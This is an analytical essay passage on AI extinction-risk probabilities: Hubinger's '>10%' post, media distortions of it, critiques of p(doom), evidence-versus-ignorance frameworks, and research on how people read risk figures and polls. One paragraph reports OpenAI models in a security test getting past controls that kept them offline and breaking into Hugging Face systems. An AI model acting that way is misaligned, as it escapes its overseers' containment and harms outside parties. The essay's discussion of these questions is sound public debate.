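*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) includes both of Hinton's figures in the table. The essay is from a research institute that expects superintelligent AI built with today's methods to kill everyone. Hinton has since said 10–20%. He also told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

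### Coxon and Hubinger

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his thread had 169 million views by 13 September.

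Coxon later said that a July incident had helped prompt him to speak out. According to Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, OpenAI models undergoing a security test had got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up.

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which tries to give AI systems the goals people intend them to have. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes both sentences and wonders whether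 the cheerful exclamation mark helped make the post famous.

"More than 10%" is a lower limit, so Hubinger's best guess could be 11% or 60%. He had earlier put his "chance of existential risk from AI" at about 80%, according to Wright. The two figures are compatible because people could survive an existential catastrophe, and it could come after the decade ends. "AI could kill all humans" literally describes an ability, but most readers took Hubinger to mean that there was more than a 10% chance of it happening. On that reading, his figure for extinction within ten years is over five times the 2026 expert panel's median estimate for a much smaller disaster by 2050.

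Some news outlets reported the figure more carefully than others. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* also included the ten-year deadline. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* left it out. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) kept the deadline but dropped "more than", which turned a lower limit into an estimate. Maxwell's summary included Hubinger's view that current risks were low, but it added a condition to the 10%, "without proper safeguards", that was not in Hubinger's sentence.

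The Alaskan radio station 650 KENI replaced both the number and the decade with "soon" in the title of *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026). The News International's headline, *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026), omitted the number and attributed the warning to more than one researcher, although the article gave the figure correctly. Wright reported that Hubinger had "confidently declared" the figure, but Hubinger had written "I personally think".

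### The first responses

Anthropic did not disown either man. According to paddo, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, and set out a plan under which the company would keep building AI.

Coxon had told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) rejects that forecast but defends Coxon against personal attacks. Marcus thinks Coxon was well placed to describe what people inside the companies believe. Working at a laboratory for three years makes someone a good witness to the opinions held there, but those opinions may still be wrong.

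Security specialists were more interested in the break-ins that had already happened. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that these had generally been security incidents, a kind of problem people have decades of practice fighting. He declined to predict the future and admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work.

On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society told its president in a letter that people should be very worried about how fast AI is developing. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) presents the letter partly as an answer to people who dismiss such warnings as industry hype, since mathematicians can see the progress for themselves. Terence Tao, who published Green's post on his blog, supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with AI companies.

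### Three grounds for a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor had made the fullest argument against such figures two years earlier, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments acting on these probabilities, though not in principle to putting probabilities on one-off events. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster can supply one in only three ways: by counting similar events, by calculating from a reliable theory, or by asking people to trust the forecaster's judgement.

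To estimate a probability by counting past events, a forecaster needs a reference class, a set of events similar enough to the one in question. A car insurer can use other drivers in the same city, and choosing a different set might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction by AI, people have proposed using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

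A good theory can replace a long record of past events. Astronomers use physics to extend the record of small asteroid impacts to ones large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Forecasters have no comparable theory of AI. Some have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain. That assumption is shaky, and even if it holds, predicting when such AI will arrive doesn't show whether people would stay in control of it.

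The only remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, so Narayanan and Kapoor turn to the 2022 tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. After the AI specialists had spent months trying to persuade one another, the middle half of their answers for extinction by 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range. The forecasters' written reasons contained few quantitative models and a lot of speculation. For example, one forecaster suggested that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

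Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions can't justify trusting their estimate of extinction risk, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerating rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. Each forecasts a different set of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With the logarithmic score, a standard way of scoring forecasts, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

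That number is so large because only one event in a hundred is rare enough for the two to disagree about. A test made up only of rare events would work much faster. If a forecaster gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and none of them happens, the rule of three suggests that the forecasts are too high. But a forecaster who passed a test on shark attacks and dam failures might still be hopeless at forecasting superintelligence, which has no reference class.

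Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score also encourages higher estimates, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong. They mention that forecasters might also have reasons to guess too low, but leave those aside because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict AI.

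Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and should not restrict AI development, because they think restrictions would probably increase the danger. A reader objected below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know that restrictions would raise it, and that the policies should also work if the risk is high. This is a good objection because, although Narayanan and Kapoor show that 10% has weak support, 0.01% has no better support, and letting development continue is easier to defend if the true figure is low.

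Another reader raised a problem that applies even to perfect forecasters. The chance of an asteroid impact if nobody intervenes is clearly defined, and a government can compare it with the chance after sending a spacecraft. AI has no such baseline. Companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions, so "the risk if nobody works on safety" describes a world that will never exist. A single p(doom) combines the danger with a guess about what people will do to prevent it, and it can't be used to tell how much any particular law would help.

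Narayanan and Kapoor thought that if anyone deserved trust, it was the superforecasters, whose median estimate was 0.38%. The superforecasters have since proved no more accurate than the specialists overall, and worse at predicting AI's progress.

### What is the number for?

Harford, an economist and columnist, asks what people hope to achieve by making forecasts. Some forecasts are small talk, and others are bids for attention or reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by advertising the predictions that had come true. Some forecasts, such as weather forecasts, help people make decisions, but even an accurate one may leave out what matters. Harford describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast how much computing power people would want in the 1980s and 1990s, but didn't consider whether they would get it from mainframes or from laptops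 and games consoles.

Similarly, a government could not use a correct p(doom) to decide whether to worry about stolen bioweapon designs or an AI that resists being switched off. Harford doubts that exchanging these numbers is a good way to begin serious conversations about AI, and fears that they distract from other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics.

Gold (2026), a software engineer, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that when the head of alignment science at a leading company says 10%, most people assume he has data or a model to support the figure, as an epidemiologist would. Gold does not object to warnings and asks only that researchers leave out the number.

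Critics also questioned the motive behind Hubinger's post. Anthropic was weeks from offering its shares to the public, at a valuation that might reach $2 trillion, and many people took the post for either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The computer scientist Cal Newport had already accused the industry of "doom trolling" that June. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed, and Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in AI makes people less reliable commentators on it. Wright sees some truth in the charge, because companies can cite the danger as a reason that they, rather than somebody worse, should build the technology.

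Drake Thomas, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that he and his colleagues were simply scared and "it's not galaxy brained marketing". In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. The companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and Alexander thinks frightening the public would be a very stupid way to sell a product.

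The first two points are strong evidence that the fear is sincere, though a sincere belief can still be inaccurate or convenient. But Hubinger's high figure is unusual for someone who works for a company that profits from AI, and he also said that the company had no plan to deal with the risk. By contrast, NASA's managers, who needed the Shuttle to fly, gave a risk a thousand times lower than their engineers did, and Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory was millions of times lower than his critics'.

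### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the scenarios as well as the numbers. On 20 September, Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker 2026) because, he said, such debates reward clever put-downs, but he repeated that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous". He mainly argues that intelligence is not a quantity of power that can grow without limit. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

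In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that he needs only the modest claim that each generation of models has been more capable than the last and that at some point they will surpass people. He lists occasions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 when Pinker doubted that the models would improve much, shortly before they did.

Alexander is right that Pinker's record on that question is poor, but Pinker's point about experiments still holds. A system cleverer than any human might still need months in a laboratory to make a weapon, which would give people time to notice. Even if Alexander is right about every future generation of models, his own estimate of between one in five and one in three could still be wrong.

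In November, Pinker (2026) mocked that estimate in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, noting that it made extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. He also called such figures "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins (2026) quotes with approval in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. The two criticisms don't fit together very well. Comparing the numbers with election odds is pointless if they only reflect a mood, and if the comparison makes them look absurdly high, then Pinker has a lower probability in mind.

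### The case for giving one

Defenders of numbers argue that warnings without them can hide large disagreements. In 2023 many leading AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the statement but praise its bluntness and prefer it to false precision. Yet someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both sign it.

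Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, has also warned of the danger without giving a number. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better alignment, and that "most people could die", Axios reports. His warning has no deadline, and one reader might take "could" to mean 5% while another takes it to mean 60%, so they would disagree about what to do.

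Narayanan and Kapoor use a remark by Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, as evidence against giving numbers. Khan called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people whose figure was about a thousand times lower. They are right that people can interpret the same percentage very differently. But if Khan had called herself an optimist without giving a number, nobody would have discovered the disagreement.

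Refusing to give a number doesn't get rid of the judgement either. LeCun calls any figure a wild guess, but anyone who ranks AI doom below nuclear war has already placed a rough ceiling on it. Governments face the same problem, since they must either restrict AI or not. Take an invented safety rule that would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, at a cost as bad as losing 100,000 lives. With eight billion people alive and a probability *p* of extinction, the rule is worth having if

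*p* × 1/10 × 8,000,000,000 > 100,000,

which means if *p* is above 1 in 8,000, or about 0.013%. A government that rejects the rule is in effect betting that the risk is lower than that, or that the rule wouldn't work.

Such a calculation also shows when a rough figure is good enough. The sceptics of 2023, who put the risk at 0.12%, and the AI safety leaders of 2026, who put it at 25%, would both accept this rule. If the rule did as much harm as losing ten million lives, the threshold would rise to 1.25%. The tournament's specialists, at 3%, would still accept it and the superforecasters, at 0.38%, would not, so their disagreement would affect the decision. Critics can fairly answer that "a tenth of the risk" is also a guess. But the objection that tiny probabilities of enormous losses can justify anything, which Narayanan and Kapoor compare to Pascal's wager, is much weaker against a figure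 of 1% or 10%.

A number is also easier to criticise when its author shows how they reached it. *Will AI end everything*, a talk by someone who takes the risk seriously, ends with a probability but is mostly a guide to the reasoning behind it. Listeners most often said that it had helped them think about the question for themselves instead of deferring to others. Hubinger's post did not include such a guide. Narayanan and Kapoor, on the other side of the dispute, also want forecasters to publish their evidence and methods.

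### A mathematician makes up his mind slowly

Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, had worried more about climate change than about AI. In 2026 another medallist, Jacob Tsimerman, gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety and asked Gowers to advise his new institute. Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he agreed because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

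He means a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point, so his calculation holds only if the risk is at least 0.1% to begin with. The sceptics of 2023 believed it was roughly that, so they would have to think that mathematicians could remove nearly all of it, whereas someone who starts from 10% would need them to remove only a hundredth.

Gowers describes the dispute as having layers. The bottom layer holds the objections everyone thinks of first, the next holds the standard replies, and the layers above hold replies to those replies. In January 2025, in a recorded conversation with the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argued that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now places most of his old arguments in the bottom layer. He also admits that he had avoided the subject because he would feel obliged to act if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction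 within five years.

He does not try to persuade readers of any particular position, and asks only that people who dismiss the risk first find out how others have answered their reasons. This is slower than trading percentages, but it shows where two people disagree. Its weakness is that the worried side has written far more than its opponents, so an argument can go unrefuted through several rounds of debate because few sceptics have replied.

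### Two kinds of 25%

Four months before Hubinger's post, Lohn had proposed a way to separate what experts know from what they are guessing. Return to his six-sided die, with one star and two blanks showing and three faces hidden. He sorts the faces into three shares that add up to one: evidence for a star (*C* = 1/6), evidence against (*N* = 2/6) and ignorance (*I* = 3/6). Then

belief = *C* = 1/6

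plausibility = 1 − *N* = 4/6

probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*) = (1/6) / (3/6) = 1/3.

Belief is the share of the evidence that supports a star, and plausibility is the share that does not rule one out. The probability is calculated from the visible faces alone. If no faces were hidden, all three numbers would be the same.

For AI, *C* is the evidence that a catastrophe will happen and *N* is the evidence that it won't. The worried specialists of 2023 began by giving AI a 25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Lohn shows that two very different experts could give that answer:

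| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who thinks the evidence is complete | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Expert who thinks almost all of it is missing | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |

One expert might put the chance at 10% because the odds are well understood, and more research would hardly change that estimate. Another might give the same figure with almost nothing to go on, and a few good experiments could move it close to 0% or 100%. A government that listened to the second expert would have much more reason to pay for those experiments before making an irreversible decision. Axios notes that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while to anyone else it sounds like the head of safety at Boeing announcing a one in ten chance of disaster. Hubinger's "more than 10%" could be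 either kind of estimate.

The same method can also make a disagreement look smaller. The sceptics of 2023 started at 0.1% and the worried group at 25%, which is 250 times higher, but both could have had the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The sceptics would then have thought there was strong evidence against catastrophe (0.4995), and the worried group would have seen hardly any (0.0015). They would be disagreeing about the evidence against catastrophe, so more stories about how AI might kill everyone would not help. Nobody asked the groups about this, so Lohn cannot say whether it is true of them.

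Lohn suggests that officials go on asking for probabilities but add two questions: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? That costs almost nothing. Combining the answers is harder. Suppose that one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both count everything else as ignorance, their combined belief is

1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 0.32.

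If both experts count everything else as evidence against catastrophe, the combined belief falls to 0.03 under one standard rule and 0.042 under another. The result changes about tenfold depending on what the experts meant by "everything else", and people used to giving a single percentage may never have thought about what they meant. Lohn concedes that the rules can produce strange results and that belief and plausibility, like probability, are attempts "to quantify the unknowable". Experts have also had much less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability.

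## How people understand small probabilities of disaster

People who read Hubinger's "more than 10%" had to decide what it meant and how worried to be. For about fifty years, psychologists have studied how people understand such statements, but mostly ones about rain, disease, unemployment and climate change. Experiments on AI are recent, and the ones described here varied what people read about the danger, not its stated probability. Most of the evidence about how people respond to numbers therefore comes from other subjects, and some of it applies to extinction better than the rest.

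### "Very unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gives ordinary words fixed meanings. According to Verma, Howgego and Padma, "unlikely" means a chance below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1%.

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether the public reads the words that way, in a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages (Budescu 2016). Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. In every sample their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than it does. Participants who saw a numerical range beside each term came closer to the intended meanings than those who had the IPCC's table of definitions.

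*Verbal Probabilities* (2019) reports a similar experiment on 924 people, using the vocabulary of the US intelligence agencies. With no guide to the terms, 32% of interpretations matched the official meaning. With the range in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", 66% did. Putting the ranges in a pop-up or behind a link did not help much. The two official vocabularies also differ, so a 15% chance is "very unlikely" to an intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to a climate scientist.

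The IPCC's probability terms are poorly suited to global catastrophes. The lowest term covers everything under 1%, so it applies equally to one in 500 and to the Brookhaven committee's one in 50 billion. An expert who gives AI a 9% chance of killing everyone could correctly call that "very unlikely". Readers also tend to read the same word as a higher probability when the outcome is worse. If that holds for the end of the world, Glashow and Wilson had good reason to complain that the word "unlikely" did not calm anyone's fears about the collider.

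### One in 1,000, 0.1% or 10 in 10,000

A chance of 1 in 1,000 is the same as a chance of 0.1%, but many people can't convert one into the other. In 1997 Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and colleagues asked 287 American women to express 1 in 1,000 as a percentage, and about a fifth got it right.

Even people who assess risk for a living can judge the same probability differently depending on how it is written. In 2000 Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient from hospital. Some read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, and 41% of them refused to discharge him. Others read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so, and 21% refused. Slovic's explanation is that people picture twenty violent men when they read "20 out of 100" but not when they read "20%".

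A big count can outweigh a higher rate. Kimihiko Yamagishi found in 1997 that students rated a disease as more dangerous when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, though the second is nearly twice as deadly. But in 2011 Stefania Pighin and colleagues found that smaller numbers made medical risks seem larger. People judged 1 in 200 to be a bigger chance than 5 in 1,000, though the two are equal. Later work by Miroslav Sirota and colleagues confirmed this effect but found it smaller than first reported. The most likely reason for the conflict is that Yamagishi's students were comparing 1,286 deaths with 24, a difference that was hard to miss. In Pighin's study both numbers were small, and it is easy to imagine being the one person in 200.

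All these formats count people. A doctor might see 20 such patients out of 100, but nobody can picture 10 Earths out of 10,000. The choice of format may still matter for extinction, since asking college graduates for odds instead of percentages, and giving them some examples, lowered their estimates by a factor of nearly a million. But that experiment measured people's own estimates, so it doesn't show how they react to someone else's.

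### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Scientists sometimes leave out the uncertainty in a figure because they fear that the public will trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this on 5,780 people in five experiments. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an official estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work in the UK. Some participants saw only the estimate. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a vague warning that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust on a seven-point scale, with these average results across the three topics:

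| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and vague warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The vague warning lowered trust in the number by more than chance could explain, but the small drop for the range could have been chance. Van der Bles and colleagues pooled four experiments and found that vague warnings lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, and ranges lowered it by 0.15. Ranges made almost no difference to trust in the source.

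When the researchers doubled or halved the range, or changed "somewhat" to "a lot" or "slightly", people hardly changed their view of how uncertain the number was. A range limits how wrong the figure can be, while "somewhat higher or lower" sets no clear limit, but this may only partly explain why people respond to them differently.

The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Some of the 1,531 readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The second group noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and the statisticians just as much. Adding only the word "estimated" made no measurable difference, and the word "around" made none in an earlier experiment. So a scientist who says "around 10%" may think they have told readers the number is a guess when readers haven't noticed.

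*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 10,519 people in several countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ranges again slightly lowered trust in the number and left trust in the source unchanged, while vague warnings lowered both. A follow-up found much the same for ranges around projections, which are more like a forecast of catastrophe than last month's unemployment figure is.

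AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, concludes in its *Paper Summary* that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public "is fine". That is right for official statistics but less certain for AI, where the ranges are much wider. The closest test used a fall in unemployment of 116,000 with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, a thirteenfold spread. People trusted that number about as much as one with no range, though trust fell when the text gave the range without the 116,000. None of these experiments tested ranges close to as wide as those for AI. The middle half of the AI specialists in the 2022 tournament spanned a 48-fold range, and Lohn's least informed expert would report anything from 0.1% to 99.7%.

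The source matters too. Participants were judging statisticians and civil servants, whom they trusted moderately. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted in September 2026, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People might see a range from one of those companies as a sign of honesty or as another reason to doubt the company.

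### How much weight does 1% carry?

In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to put a price on gambles with stated odds. A curve fitted to their answers turns a probability *p* into the weight it carries in a decision:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ).

For losses, γ was about 0.69. At that value, a 1% chance of losing money counts as about 4%, and a 10% chance as about 17%. So the students knew the odds but acted as if small risks were larger than they were.

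The gambles involved no probability below 1%, so there is little reason to trust the curve at one in a million, where it would inflate the probability about 70 times. Kahneman and Tversky had written in 1979 that people either exaggerate very small probabilities or ignore them. Gary McClelland and colleagues observed both responses in a 1993 laboratory study of insurance. Faced with a small chance of a loss, some people would pay nothing for cover and others would pay far more than the expected loss, so hardly anyone was close to the average.

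Learning the odds from experience can also reverse the result. In a 2004 study, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues let some people learn the odds of a gamble by trying it repeatedly, while others read a description. Those who read the description gave rare outcomes too much weight, and those who tried the gamble gave them too little, partly because many of them never saw the rare outcome, just as nobody has experienced human extinction.

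### Dread

In the 1970s Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked small groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power first. Experts ranked it 20th, and their rankings roughly followed the number of deaths each caused in a year.

The others thought nuclear power killed fewer people in a typical year than anything else on the list, so overestimating deaths does not explain how they ranked it. Their rankings followed other qualities, which Slovic later sorted into two groups. The first, which he called dread, includes how uncontrollable, catastrophic and forced on people a hazard seems, and the second includes how new, invisible and poorly understood it is. Comparing death rates, as the Reactor Safety Study did with reactors and meteors, leaves out most of these qualities.

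Strong feelings also make people less sensitive to the odds. In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students what they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or getting an electric shock:

| Chance of it happening | To avoid losing $20 | To avoid a shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

For the money, the typical payment rose 18 times as the chance went from 1% to 99%. For the shock, it didn't even double.

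Survey evidence suggests that people don't panic at every probability of extinction, however small. The Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction, but would make it society's highest priority only at 30%. Tversky and Kahneman's curve weights 5% as about 11%, which is still far below that threshold. AI does have most of the qualities on Slovic's lists. But the students' reactions to a possible shock may not carry over to extinction, because they knew roughly what a shock feels like and no participant in any study has experienced an extinction.

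### Reading warnings about AI

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. The researchers surveyed Americans before and after having them read seven or eight pages of article excerpts, and kept only the 815 who passed a reading test. Saying that models "think and make decisions" had little or no effect compared with neutral wording.

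For comparison, 97 participants instead read about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Their views then shifted substantially, including on whether people might lose control of AI. So reading in one sitting can change opinions, at least for the few minutes until the second survey. But this comparison did not test how people respond to a probability, and people who have just read several warnings may guess which answers the researchers expect.

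Some critics worry that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments, in which people read headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits. More than 10,000 people in the US and UK took part, according to DIZH, a digital research programme of Zurich's universities. Those who read about catastrophe remained just as concerned about present harms. The experiments did not address Harford's fear that p(doom) distracts people from nuclear war and pandemics.

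Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that public concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, while talk of extinction has not produced lasting public action. The apparent conflict with Hou and colleagues reflects the two teams' different aims, since a reader can come to believe that AI is dangerous without doing anything about it. Trippenbach and Scala's team also includes campaigners, so it had a practical interest in finding a message that works.

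Specialists are harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts became only slightly more concerned after reading articles on AI safety, and the change was too small to be conclusive. The experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Learning about the danger might make people worry, or people who already worry might choose to learn about it.

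### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard by Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

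Among the 89 people matched across both surveys, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 people did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven bands, and the median moved only from the 40–60% band to the next one up.

Those who knew least about the subject moved most:

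| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The last row reflects just two people changing their minds. But the general pattern is to be expected, since experts had probably heard the arguments already. Newcomers also became much more confident in their answers after hearing about an hour of discussion, most of it from one side's best-known advocate.

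Before the event, people who knew a lot about the subject were no more worried than people who knew little, unlike in the survey of AI experts. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, so even the newcomers were already worried. Beforehand, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

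The answer bands may have raised the estimates as well. The lowest was "under 5%", so a person who thought the chance was one in a million had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 4%, and the analysis counted both as 2.5%. Five of the seven bands started at 20% or higher, which could lead an unsure person to think a figure like 50% was normal. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. There was no comparison group, such as people who attended a talk by a sceptic.

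### Polls before and after September 2026

Hubinger's post appeared to frighten the public. A week later, the firm Public First polled Americans for Politico. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, gives the fullest breakdown. According to the report, 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% saw a small one and 7% saw none.

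News outlets reported these answers very differently. Sputnik led its report with the 78% who saw any risk at all. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) left out those who thought the risk was small. In *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the Express Tribune said that about two-thirds "warn of moderate risk", although that group included the people who thought destruction almost certain.

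Pollsters had asked about extinction before the post too. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, and Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports one of 3,008 registered voters. Set side by side, the polls could be mistaken for a trend:

| When | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
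| October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | The risk that AI destroys humanity is at least moderate | 63% |
| Late September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The difference in wording explains the apparent near-tripling of concern in the four months from June better than a change in opinion does. It is easier to be "somewhat concerned" that something "could" happen than to say that it is likely. The October 2025 figure was also already twice June's, and it is unlikely that half of the worried public calmed down over the winter.

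Answers to questions that pollsters repeated word for word changed much less. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September, after three weeks of headlines about extinction, 53% did. The question was about daily life, so opinion on extinction could still have changed, but there was no general surge of hostility to AI.

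Earlier changes were larger. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked for years whether the growing use of AI makes people more concerned than excited. The share saying it does rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, the months after ChatGPT came out, and was still 52% in June 2026. Between 2023 and 2026, however, liberals and conservatives diverged on extinction. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

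The word "likely" is also hard to interpret. Half of Americans called the destruction of humanity by AI somewhat or very likely, yet Coleman and colleagues found a median estimate of only 5% for human extinction from any cause this century. The polls had different samples, and the first set no deadline. But some people probably tick "somewhat likely" for a danger they would put at 5% if asked for a number, much as Budescu's readers took "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the writers intended.

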